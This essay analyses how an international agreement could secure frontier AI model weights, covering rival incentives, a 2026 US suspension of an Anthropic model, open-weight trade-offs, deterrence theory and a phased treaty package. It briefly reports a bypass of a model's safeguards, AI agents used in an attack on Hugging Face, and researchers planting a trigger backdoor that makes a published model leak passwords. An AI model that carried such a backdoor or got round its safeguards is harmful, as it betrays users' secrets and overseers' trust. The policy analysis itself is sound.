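The developer earns more by refusing the measures, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both refuse and get nothing, although each would have gained $700 million if both had adopted them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A binding agreement solves it by removing the two outcomes in which only one company adopts the measures, but it works only if each company believes inspectors would catch the other cheating.

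The table leaves out the cost of releasing new products later, which both laboratories bear when they both slow down. If that delay cost each of them more than $700 million a year, neither would want the agreement out of self-interest, and governments would have to impose it for the public's sake.

### What developers' own policies say about rivals

Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026 partly fits this account. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix with that title.

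In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus follows the same pattern. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will slow its pace only if the whole industry does. Evaluators slow a company down very little, so it can let them in before its rivals do. Slowing down alone would put Anthropic in the top right corner of the table. According to thezvi, Anthropic also claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, which would make any delay to research more damaging.

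The prospectus also warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, and that tighter Western rules could let companies in less regulated regions grow faster (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). These warnings are weaker evidence, because companies fill a prospectus with every risk their lawyers can think of, partly to protect themselves from being sued later.

Competition, too, is only part of the explanation. Karnofsky dropped the old promise partly because of the pressure to understate capabilities. Anthropic also says it accepted a training delay of at least six weeks, which would use up more than a third of a four-month lead, so a developer will sometimes accept a limited disadvantage on its own.

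According to IFP, an earlier Google DeepMind plan required only SL2 for a model that would bring a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". IFP sees such low targets as a sign that competition holds security back. But IFP's description of the plan mentions no condition about competitors, so the company may have thought that stronger security cost too much or that the danger was remote.

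Developers ask for common rules when a restriction applies to only one of them. After the American government suspended Anthropic's two newest models in June, the company called for regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers".

### The sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real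 time, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the single demonstration attack in the report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

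Some burdens on Anthropic continued after the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, dedicated research teams and a significant allocation of computing power.

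Anthropic has not published a figure for the lost sales. Its revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of the year, so losing all of it for eighteen and a half days would have cost roughly $1.7 billion. The real loss must have been far smaller, because Fable 5 was three days old and the company's other models stayed on sale. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, mentions partial refunds for subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June. The prospectus warns of "material revenue losses", but Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) connects that phrase to events in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department called the company a supply-chain risk. For the June order, the stated risk is damage to Anthropic's reputation.

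Customers also faced extra work. National Law Review advised them to find every internal tool that sent requests to the suspended models, including any that switch to the newest model automatically, and to consider whether foreign employees could reach the models indirectly.

The directive concerned access rather than custody, so Anthropic did not have to move or destroy any copy of the weights. A company that has a year to build an identity-checking system can cut off only the users a rule covers, but without notice it has to cut off all its users. Custody terms could cause the same disruption if, for instance, a cloud company failed an inspection and had to delete its copy that evening, so the agreement should give hosts time to move their customers elsewhere.

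### Publishing a model rules out custody of it

A business that ran a downloaded model on its own servers would have kept working through those weeks, which is a strong practical argument for open-weight models. But an agreement would have to forbid publishing the weights of any model its custody rules covered, because a developer can't count the copies of a file that anyone may download, or choose who handles them.

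Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions on 24 July 2026. Its signatories argue that American leadership will depend on spreading AI through the whole economy rather than on controlling one dominant model, Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. Open weights spare small companies the cost of training a model from scratch, spread the gains beyond a few firms, and give users control over their data. Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the early signatories, and Google and OpenAI added their support later. The signatories also warn that "premature restrictions" could stifle competition or push innovation abroad, according to Mint.

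Three days after the letter, Nvidia and more than thirty other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to share security tools. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI models. Nvidia says that closed AI services could not tell the investigators from the attackers and blocked parts of the investigation. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. (Mint says in one place that the attackers used the Chinese model, but the rest of its article agrees with Shivam that the defenders did.)

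The example shows that defenders sometimes need a capable model that won't refuse their requests and that nobody can switch off. It is weaker evidence for making the most powerful models public. GLM 5.2 was already available and good enough for the job, so an agreement that didn't restrict existing models would not have hindered Hugging Face. Trusted defenders could also get closed models with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5's partners did, although the government withdrew that access within three days.

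Microsoft and NVIDIA, two of the letter's supporters, also warned in a paper that others can strip the safeguards from a published model, though they added that openness alone doesn't determine how risky a system is, Help Net Security reports. The right to inspect a model may also protect users less than it seems to. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a published Alibaba model, which then disclosed a project's passwords and keys when given a trigger. They doubted that most companies' security tools would detect this.

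Anthropic supported neither the letter nor the alliance, and disputes the claim that openness inherently favours defenders. It also objects to distillation, which the letter treats as a legitimate engineering method, proposing targeted legal measures for unlawful extraction. In a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic alleged that people associated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with its models in six weeks. Alibaba denied this. If the figures are right, each account averaged about 27 exchanges a day, which would look like normal use by a busy customer. Both sides have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

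A ban on publication would hit Chinese developers especially hard, because many of the most advanced open-weight models are Chinese, according to Mint. A company such as Anthropic, which already keeps its weights private, would have to guard them better, while a company that publishes its best models would have to stop and sell access from its own servers instead. Foreign customers who chose a downloadable model to keep their data in their own country might not accept that. Chinese developers would also have reason to suspect the motive for the ban, because American lawmakers were already considering limits on Chinese AI in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over distillation.

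Small firms that build on published models would no longer get better ones. Under a halt they would fall no further behind, since nobody else would get a better model either. Under conditional limits, the large developers would keep improving their unpublished models, and their lead would grow every year.

### Compromises on open weights

A capability cut-off would let developers publish any model that scored below an agreed level on dangerous tasks. Most published models would probably stay legal, and the small firms that depend on them would lose little. But if a month of outside fine-tuning raises a published model above that level, the parties can't recall it. The publication limit should therefore be well below the level at which custody rules begin, and models between the two would stay unpublished under lighter security. Developers of open models would object to that margin, because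 their best models would fall inside it.

A delayed release would require a developer to keep a new model in custody for perhaps a year before publishing it. Security teams could use that time to find and fix the weaknesses that the model would help attackers exploit. In an open race, the model would also fall well behind newer models during the year, making its release safer for the public but the delay more expensive for the developer. Under a halt, the model would not fall behind, so a delay would help only if defences had improved. The parties could tie release to a new round of tests instead of a date, but developers would then not know when they could publish.

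Exempting models that are already public barely weakens the agreement, because nobody can recall them. The exemption would also have to cover ordinary fine-tuned versions of these models, or thousands of small companies would break the rules on the first day. But a developer that expected the ban could publish its best model a week before the ban took effect, and that model would be permanently exempt. The exemption should therefore cover only models published before the negotiations became public.

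## What the terms cost states, and what could make them accept

A government would judge an agreement by whether the terms would leave it weaker against its rivals, rather than by lost sales, as a company can. That depends on how good the country's models are when the talks begin.

### The leader has the most to protect and the most to declare

Terms that prevent theft most help the leading state, currently the United States, because its weights are the most worth stealing. Scher and colleagues count the end of the American technological lead among the costs of their plan. Custody rules would protect what remained of that lead during a halt, so they are part of what the United States would get in return for stopping.

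The leader would also have to declare more models at more sites than anyone else, and a longer list gives thieves more information. But a declaration reveals only what the rival doesn't already know. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes Western laboratories as lax about security and Chinese laboratories as probably much harder to infiltrate, partly because the Chinese state faces few limits on domestic surveillance. If that is right, Beijing may already know much of what an American declaration would contain, and a shorter Chinese declaration could reveal more. Each government could therefore sincerely believe that it was giving away more than it received.

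### The follower loses a way to catch up

A country that is behind in AI can catch up by training better models, imitating its rival's models through distillation, or stealing the weights. A halt on training would rule out the first, and limits on who may buy access would make imitation harder. If custody rules also prevented theft, the country would have little chance of closing the gap. China could reasonably see these terms as a way to keep American models ahead permanently.

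The follower does get some protection for its own weights, which criminals and foreign spies also want. Suppose that having the leader's best model would be worth 100 units to the follower, and that losing its own best model would do it 40 units of harm. Suppose also that better security on both sides cuts the yearly chance of each theft from 20% to 5%.

lost chance to steal = 0.15 × 100 = 15

protection gained = 0.15 × 40 = 6

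The follower is 9 worse off each year, so the other terms have to be worth at least 9 to it. The shortfall shrinks as the two countries' models become more alike, because a stolen model then adds less to what the thief already has. Custody terms should be easier to agree on while the gap is small. Conditional limits would also reduce the shortfall, since the follower could still catch up by training its own models.

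The leader could also encrypt its best model and store it offline, as the custody rules allow. That would give the follower less reason to fear the model, but the leader would have to give up using its most valuable asset to win the follower's consent.

### Some states could lose the right to host a model

Many countries have data centres but no frontier developer. Their governments would have to meet security standards written for the laboratories of two great powers, or stop hosting covered models. The MIRI draft already requires chips to be moved from any site that can't meet its security and monitoring requirements. It also requires clusters smaller than about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to merge into a manageable number of facilities. If an agreement applied the same rules to weights, a country with 300 chips at a university and 200 at a ministry could lose both sites.

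Under the draft, the owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. The country would lose control more than money, because its hospitals and banks would reach the model through a building on foreign territory, under foreign law. A health minister who remembered the sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5 would want to know what would prevent another.

Some hosting states could benefit from the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention the option of moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, where the other parties could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A small neutral state with good security might attract large data centres, along with jobs and influence. In return, it would have to accept the risk that one great power would destroy a data centre on its territory during a dispute with another.

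### Exempting military copies from inspection but not from protection

Armed forces would ask for an exemption. If it covered whole sites, a state could hide copies in a barracks before an inspection. Military copies would also need protection from theft, because a thief could get the same Heron-2 file from an army as from the developer.

Negotiators could therefore exempt military copies from foreign inspection but still require the armed forces to meet the same security level as civilian holders, stay within a fixed number of copies, and report any theft. The rival would have to take most of this on trust, though it could estimate how much computing power an exempt site had. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

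The United States and China might quickly agree to exempt their military sites, since both would want the exemption. India or France might refuse to sign an agreement that opened their military sites but not those of the two great powers.

### Does strong security calm a rivalry or inflame it?

Some strategists think the agreement should not make weights too secure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like it may be the default. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and model poisoning, and escalate to destroying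 data centres or chip factories.

This kind of deterrence works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified data centres to missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. A country whose data centres nobody could sabotage would have less to fear from racing for dominance, just as one that could block a retaliatory strike would have less to fear from starting a war. They also count the theft of weights as a form of covert sabotage. They think security that could withstand a superpower is implausible, and that trying to build it would make escalation more likely.

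Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, security that made theft impossible could make war more likely.

The objection from Hendrycks and colleagues applies mainly to the top of the RAND scale. They also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which requires decent security. SL3 would be enough for that and would still let major intelligence agencies get in, which only SL5 is meant to prevent.

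Other strategists draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that hardening and concealment can prevent an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail. Missile submarines had this effect because neither superpower could hope to destroy them all in a first strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Strong security also stops weights from spreading to third parties and makes a training limit more believable, since nobody can get around it by stealing weights.

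A fortified data centre is more like a missile shield if the model inside could soon give its owner a decisive advantage, because the walls then protect an attack in preparation. Otherwise it is more like a submarine, because the walls only remove a temptation to strike. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, because nobody could test such an operation and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems. If he is right, a sealed data centre is much less frightening than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. But a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain that ability might still attack, as Mueller warns.

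MAIM also assumes that each side can see what the other is building. AI Frontiers questions this, noting that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Without that visibility, a government could miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake ordinary cloud computing for a breakthrough and attack needlessly. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact red lines. For example, American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them. They also say that poor visibility is a danger of any AI race, whether or not governments adopt MAIM.

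That last reply is fair for an open race, but an agreement with inspectors is different, because a building can keep out thieves and still admit people who check what it is used for. Hendrycks and Khoja also want verification, and they oppose hardening most strongly when it comes with secrecy. Inspection therefore removes much of their case against strong security, except at sites inspectors can't enter, including any exempt military site.

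The MIRI draft relies on sabotage as well. Article XII lets a party use cyberattacks, seizures and, as a last resort, military force against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. Parties also agree not to retaliate if these actions are necessary and proportionate.

Custody rules would change how a rival could attack a data centre. An outbound bandwidth cap prevents the theft of a large file, and an isolated network keeps out hackers who might have quietly corrupted the training run, but neither protects the substation outside. A government that could no longer sabotage a rival covertly would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing the building, which is the best argument against SL5 without inspections. Scher and colleagues mention a possible substitute, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips. That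 would restore a non-violent option, but anyone who hacked the switches could cripple a whole country's AI, and no army would accept them on its own chips.

Article X of the draft agreement has a related problem. In wording that Scher and colleagues borrowed from the ABM Treaty, each party promises not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification by "national technical means", such as satellites and signals interception. The SL5 draft calls for shielded rooms and isolated networks, which also block interception. A party that took these measures could therefore violate Article X. The agreement should list the protective measures that don't count as concealment.

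### A promise not to steal

The least burdensome term would be a promise by each government not to take the other's weights. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping similarly agreed that neither government would hack to steal commercial secrets for the benefit of its own companies.

The understanding seemed to work at first. The security company FireEye found that network compromises by the China-based groups it tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The first figure predates the understanding by more than two years, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the fall the understanding caused. FireEye also thought the remaining attacks might be more sophisticated. Fortune (2016) reported that intruders had broken into at least two American companies that year and left back doors for later use, although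 FireEye saw no evidence of stolen data. The Obama administration was not yet willing to declare China fully compliant.

By spring 2018, the US Trade Representative was accusing China of violating the 2015 understanding on cyber espionage, in a report that helped prepare the way for tariffs (Mitchell (2018), *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The office had a reason to find violations because it was building a case for tariffs. But that November, when asked whether China was breaking the deal, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency also said, "We think they are" (Reuters (2018), *US accuses China of violating an anti-cyber espionage bilateral agreement*). CNAS (2018), an American think tank, saw fairly little evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the terms, and blamed ambiguities that made violations hard to demonstrate.

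Much of the ambiguity arose because the pledge banned hacking for one purpose but left spying for national security acceptable, so an investigator had to show why the hacker wanted the file. The Cipher Brief points out that the line between private and government targets meant little to Chinese leaders, since the state controls the most important parts of their economy. Weights would raise the same problem, because an army could steal a model for military research and pass it to a company a year later. A new pledge should instead ban taking, accepting or running another party's covered weights without permission, whatever the reason.

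The pledge should also cover copies in other countries. Scott Harold of RAND told The Cipher Brief that China might have redirected its economic espionage to targets elsewhere after 2015. If the pledge covered only copies on US and Chinese soil, each country could try to steal the other's models from a poorly defended data centre in a third country. China has extended such a pledge before, when it made a parallel commitment to Australia in 2017.

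Even a pledge that worked as well as the 2015 figures suggest might not protect weights. If it cut serious attempts on the leader's best model from 60 a year to ten, and each had a 10% chance of success, the yearly chance of at least one theft would fall only from above 99% to the 65% calculated earlier. The same reduction in attempts would do far more to protect an economy with many separate trade secrets.

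The pledge could not forbid spying on laboratories altogether, because the parties need intelligence to find hidden copies. An officer who gets into a network to see which models are there could often copy one too and, if caught, would say he was only checking compliance.

A state still gives up little by making a promise, and the promise gives the victim firmer grounds to respond if it is broken. In *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement*, Mussington cites officials' comments suggesting that the threat of sanctions helped produce the 2015 deal. China never admitted to earlier hacking, so it conceded little by promising to stop. A pledge on weights could name the penalty in advance, such as loss of access to the other parties' models, so the parties have less to argue about when someone breaks it.

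### What the parties can offer one another

Simultaneous entry would remove the fear of going first. Both great powers could hand over sealed declarations on the same day and then unseal them in stages. Suppose each has ten sites and reveals one a month. If one side stops, the other has revealed at most one more site than it has seen. If one state has 30 sites and the other has ten, the state with 30 could reveal three for every one the other reveals. Both would then reveal the same share of their sites, though senators in the state with 30 would certainly object that it was revealing three times as many.

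The parties can also share much about security without revealing their own defences. The RAND controls and the SL5 draft are public, so Chinese engineers can already use them. The two governments could also build a mock enclave that holds no real weights, where inspectors from both countries practise checking seals, meters and access logs. Neither government would show its best attacks there, but they could at least agree on what counts as an acceptable inspection before anyone enters a real laboratory.

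Money would help most where the recipient is willing to let foreigners in. The precedent is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which the United States began in 1991 to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet states. In 1994 it led to the International Science and Technology Center, which kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work to stop them selling their skills elsewhere. Parties to an agreement on weights could pay for an enclave in a hosting state and, under a halt, find other jobs for AI researchers. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity at monitored sites.

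The comparison is limited because the successor states were poor and the United States was no longer preparing to fight them. China can afford its own buildings and is very unlikely to let American contractors install the locks. Dismantling a missile also eliminates it permanently, whereas a state paid to delete a model could have kept another copy.

Access to models may be the best thing the leader can offer. Scher and colleagues expect security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes to attract other countries, and their plan pools resources so that countries can benefit without a full programme of their own. But under Article XIII of the draft, a party gets access to another's model only if the owner grants it, so to a follower, access looks like a favour its rival can withdraw.

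In the earlier example, the follower needed another 9 a year to make up for losing its chance to steal. It would accept reliable access worth 12, but if it thought there was an even chance that the leader would cut it off, the offer would be worth only 6 and it would refuse. The leader could make its promise more credible by committing to give a year's notice before any suspension. The leader would also have to tolerate some distillation.

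Companies could also push states to accept the terms. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms. It would enforce standards that make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, and companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of rich markets. A similar group could require its members to host covered models only with holders that meet the security standard. A country that wanted those companies' business would then have a commercial reason to sign.

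A right to leave makes an agreement easier to join only if leaving doesn't require a state to give up too much. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must surrender its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to an approved party or permanently disable them, and afterwards the others may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond earlier treaties. A small state that depends on imported chips might accept these terms, but it is hard to imagine the United States Senate approving a treaty that would require the country to give up its AI industry in order to leave.

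Lighter exit requirements could work for the terms on weights. The departing state would delete other parties' models and keep secret what it had learned about their sites. Nobody could confirm that it had done either, and a year is too short to build a new enclave elsewhere. The parties should therefore delay opening the most sensitive sites until their defences are strong enough to hold even against a former party that knows their location.

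### Security before disclosure

Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could lead to their full agreement, and call them a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, their governments set up secure channels, give notice of large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. The reports include the locations and capacities of data centres but leave out weights and algorithms. In the third, the governments negotiate limits and test ways to verify chip use. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth, and the last two are for solving the safety problems and eventually building superintelligence safely.

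The September dialogue and incident channel are small steps of the kind found in the plan's first two stages. The plan is a sensible way to build trust between governments that have little of it. But its stages include no separate duty to protect weights, so the two sides would disclose their data centres' locations before either had agreed to defend them better. They should agree on security for the weights before disclosing those locations.

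### A package over four years

Suppose the leader keeps covered weights at 30 civilian sites and the follower at 10. The hosting state has one data centre, which meets SL2 and holds a copy of Heron-2. The leader and follower join the agreement on the same day, exchange sealed declarations and promise not to steal each other's weights. The agreement sets conditional limits on training, so both can still develop new models.

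| | Leader | Follower | Hosting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of year one | Reach SL3 at all 30 sites; begin a small guaranteed supply of model access; order the hardware for SL5 | Reach SL3 at all ten sites; order the hardware for SL5 | Declare its copy; pass a breach-reporting law; choose between an upgrade and removal |
| By the end of year two | Open 15 sites to inspectors; increase the access; help pay for the host's upgrade | Open five sites to inspectors; contribute to the same fund | Reach SL3 or delete the copy |
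| By the end of year four | Open the other 15; hold the most dangerous models at SL5 or encrypted offline | Open the other five; meet the same rule for its own models | Run a shared enclave for its neighbours, limited to models that need no more than SL3 |
| What it gains | Less theft; a view into the follower's sites | Access it can plan around; protection for its own weights | Continued hosting; money and technical help |
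| Probable objection | It helps a rival and opens three sites for every one | It gives up a chance to catch up in return for a service | It pays for rules that others wrote |

Reaching SL3 in year one would be hard for a follower with little experience of American standards. In year two, the sites open in five rounds, each with three of the leader's sites and one of the follower's. Military sites stay closed to foreign inspectors throughout and are subject to a fixed cap on copies.

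Politicians in the leading country would object first to the guaranteed access. They would ask why American companies should serve a country that tried to steal from them, and whether its army would be among the users. The agreement could limit the guaranteed supply to civilian uses such as medicine and education, but the companies can't easily tell which ministry is using their servers. The leading country could instead limit volume and keep the right to suspend individual accounts for proven misuse, as long as the other country as a whole kept its supply.

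For the follower, the timing of access matters as much as the amount. If it promised to stop stealing on the first day and received nothing until year two, it would suspect that the access would never come. Access therefore starts in year one, even if the first allowance is small. The follower would also resist opening five sites, because it gives up more secrecy than a rival whose laboratories are already in the news every week. The negotiators could let it choose which five to open first, though it would probably pick the ones that reveal the least.

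The hosting state has the least bargaining power, because the others could move their models elsewhere. It would probably ask who pays for guards and upgrades after year four, once the two great powers have lost interest in the fund. A ten-year funding commitment would address this concern better than a single large grant. The hosting state would also want the right to keep running a model for its own hospitals if the model's owner withdrew from the agreement. The owner would resist, because that would leave a foreign government with a working copy of its weights.

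If one party misses a deadline, the others need a response short of ending the deal. Each step could fall due only after the verification body had confirmed the previous one, and a late party could have a 90-day grace period. After that, the others could stop opening sites or reduce access until it caught up. Security duties should continue during any such pause, because a party that lowered its defences to punish a rival would mostly help thieves.
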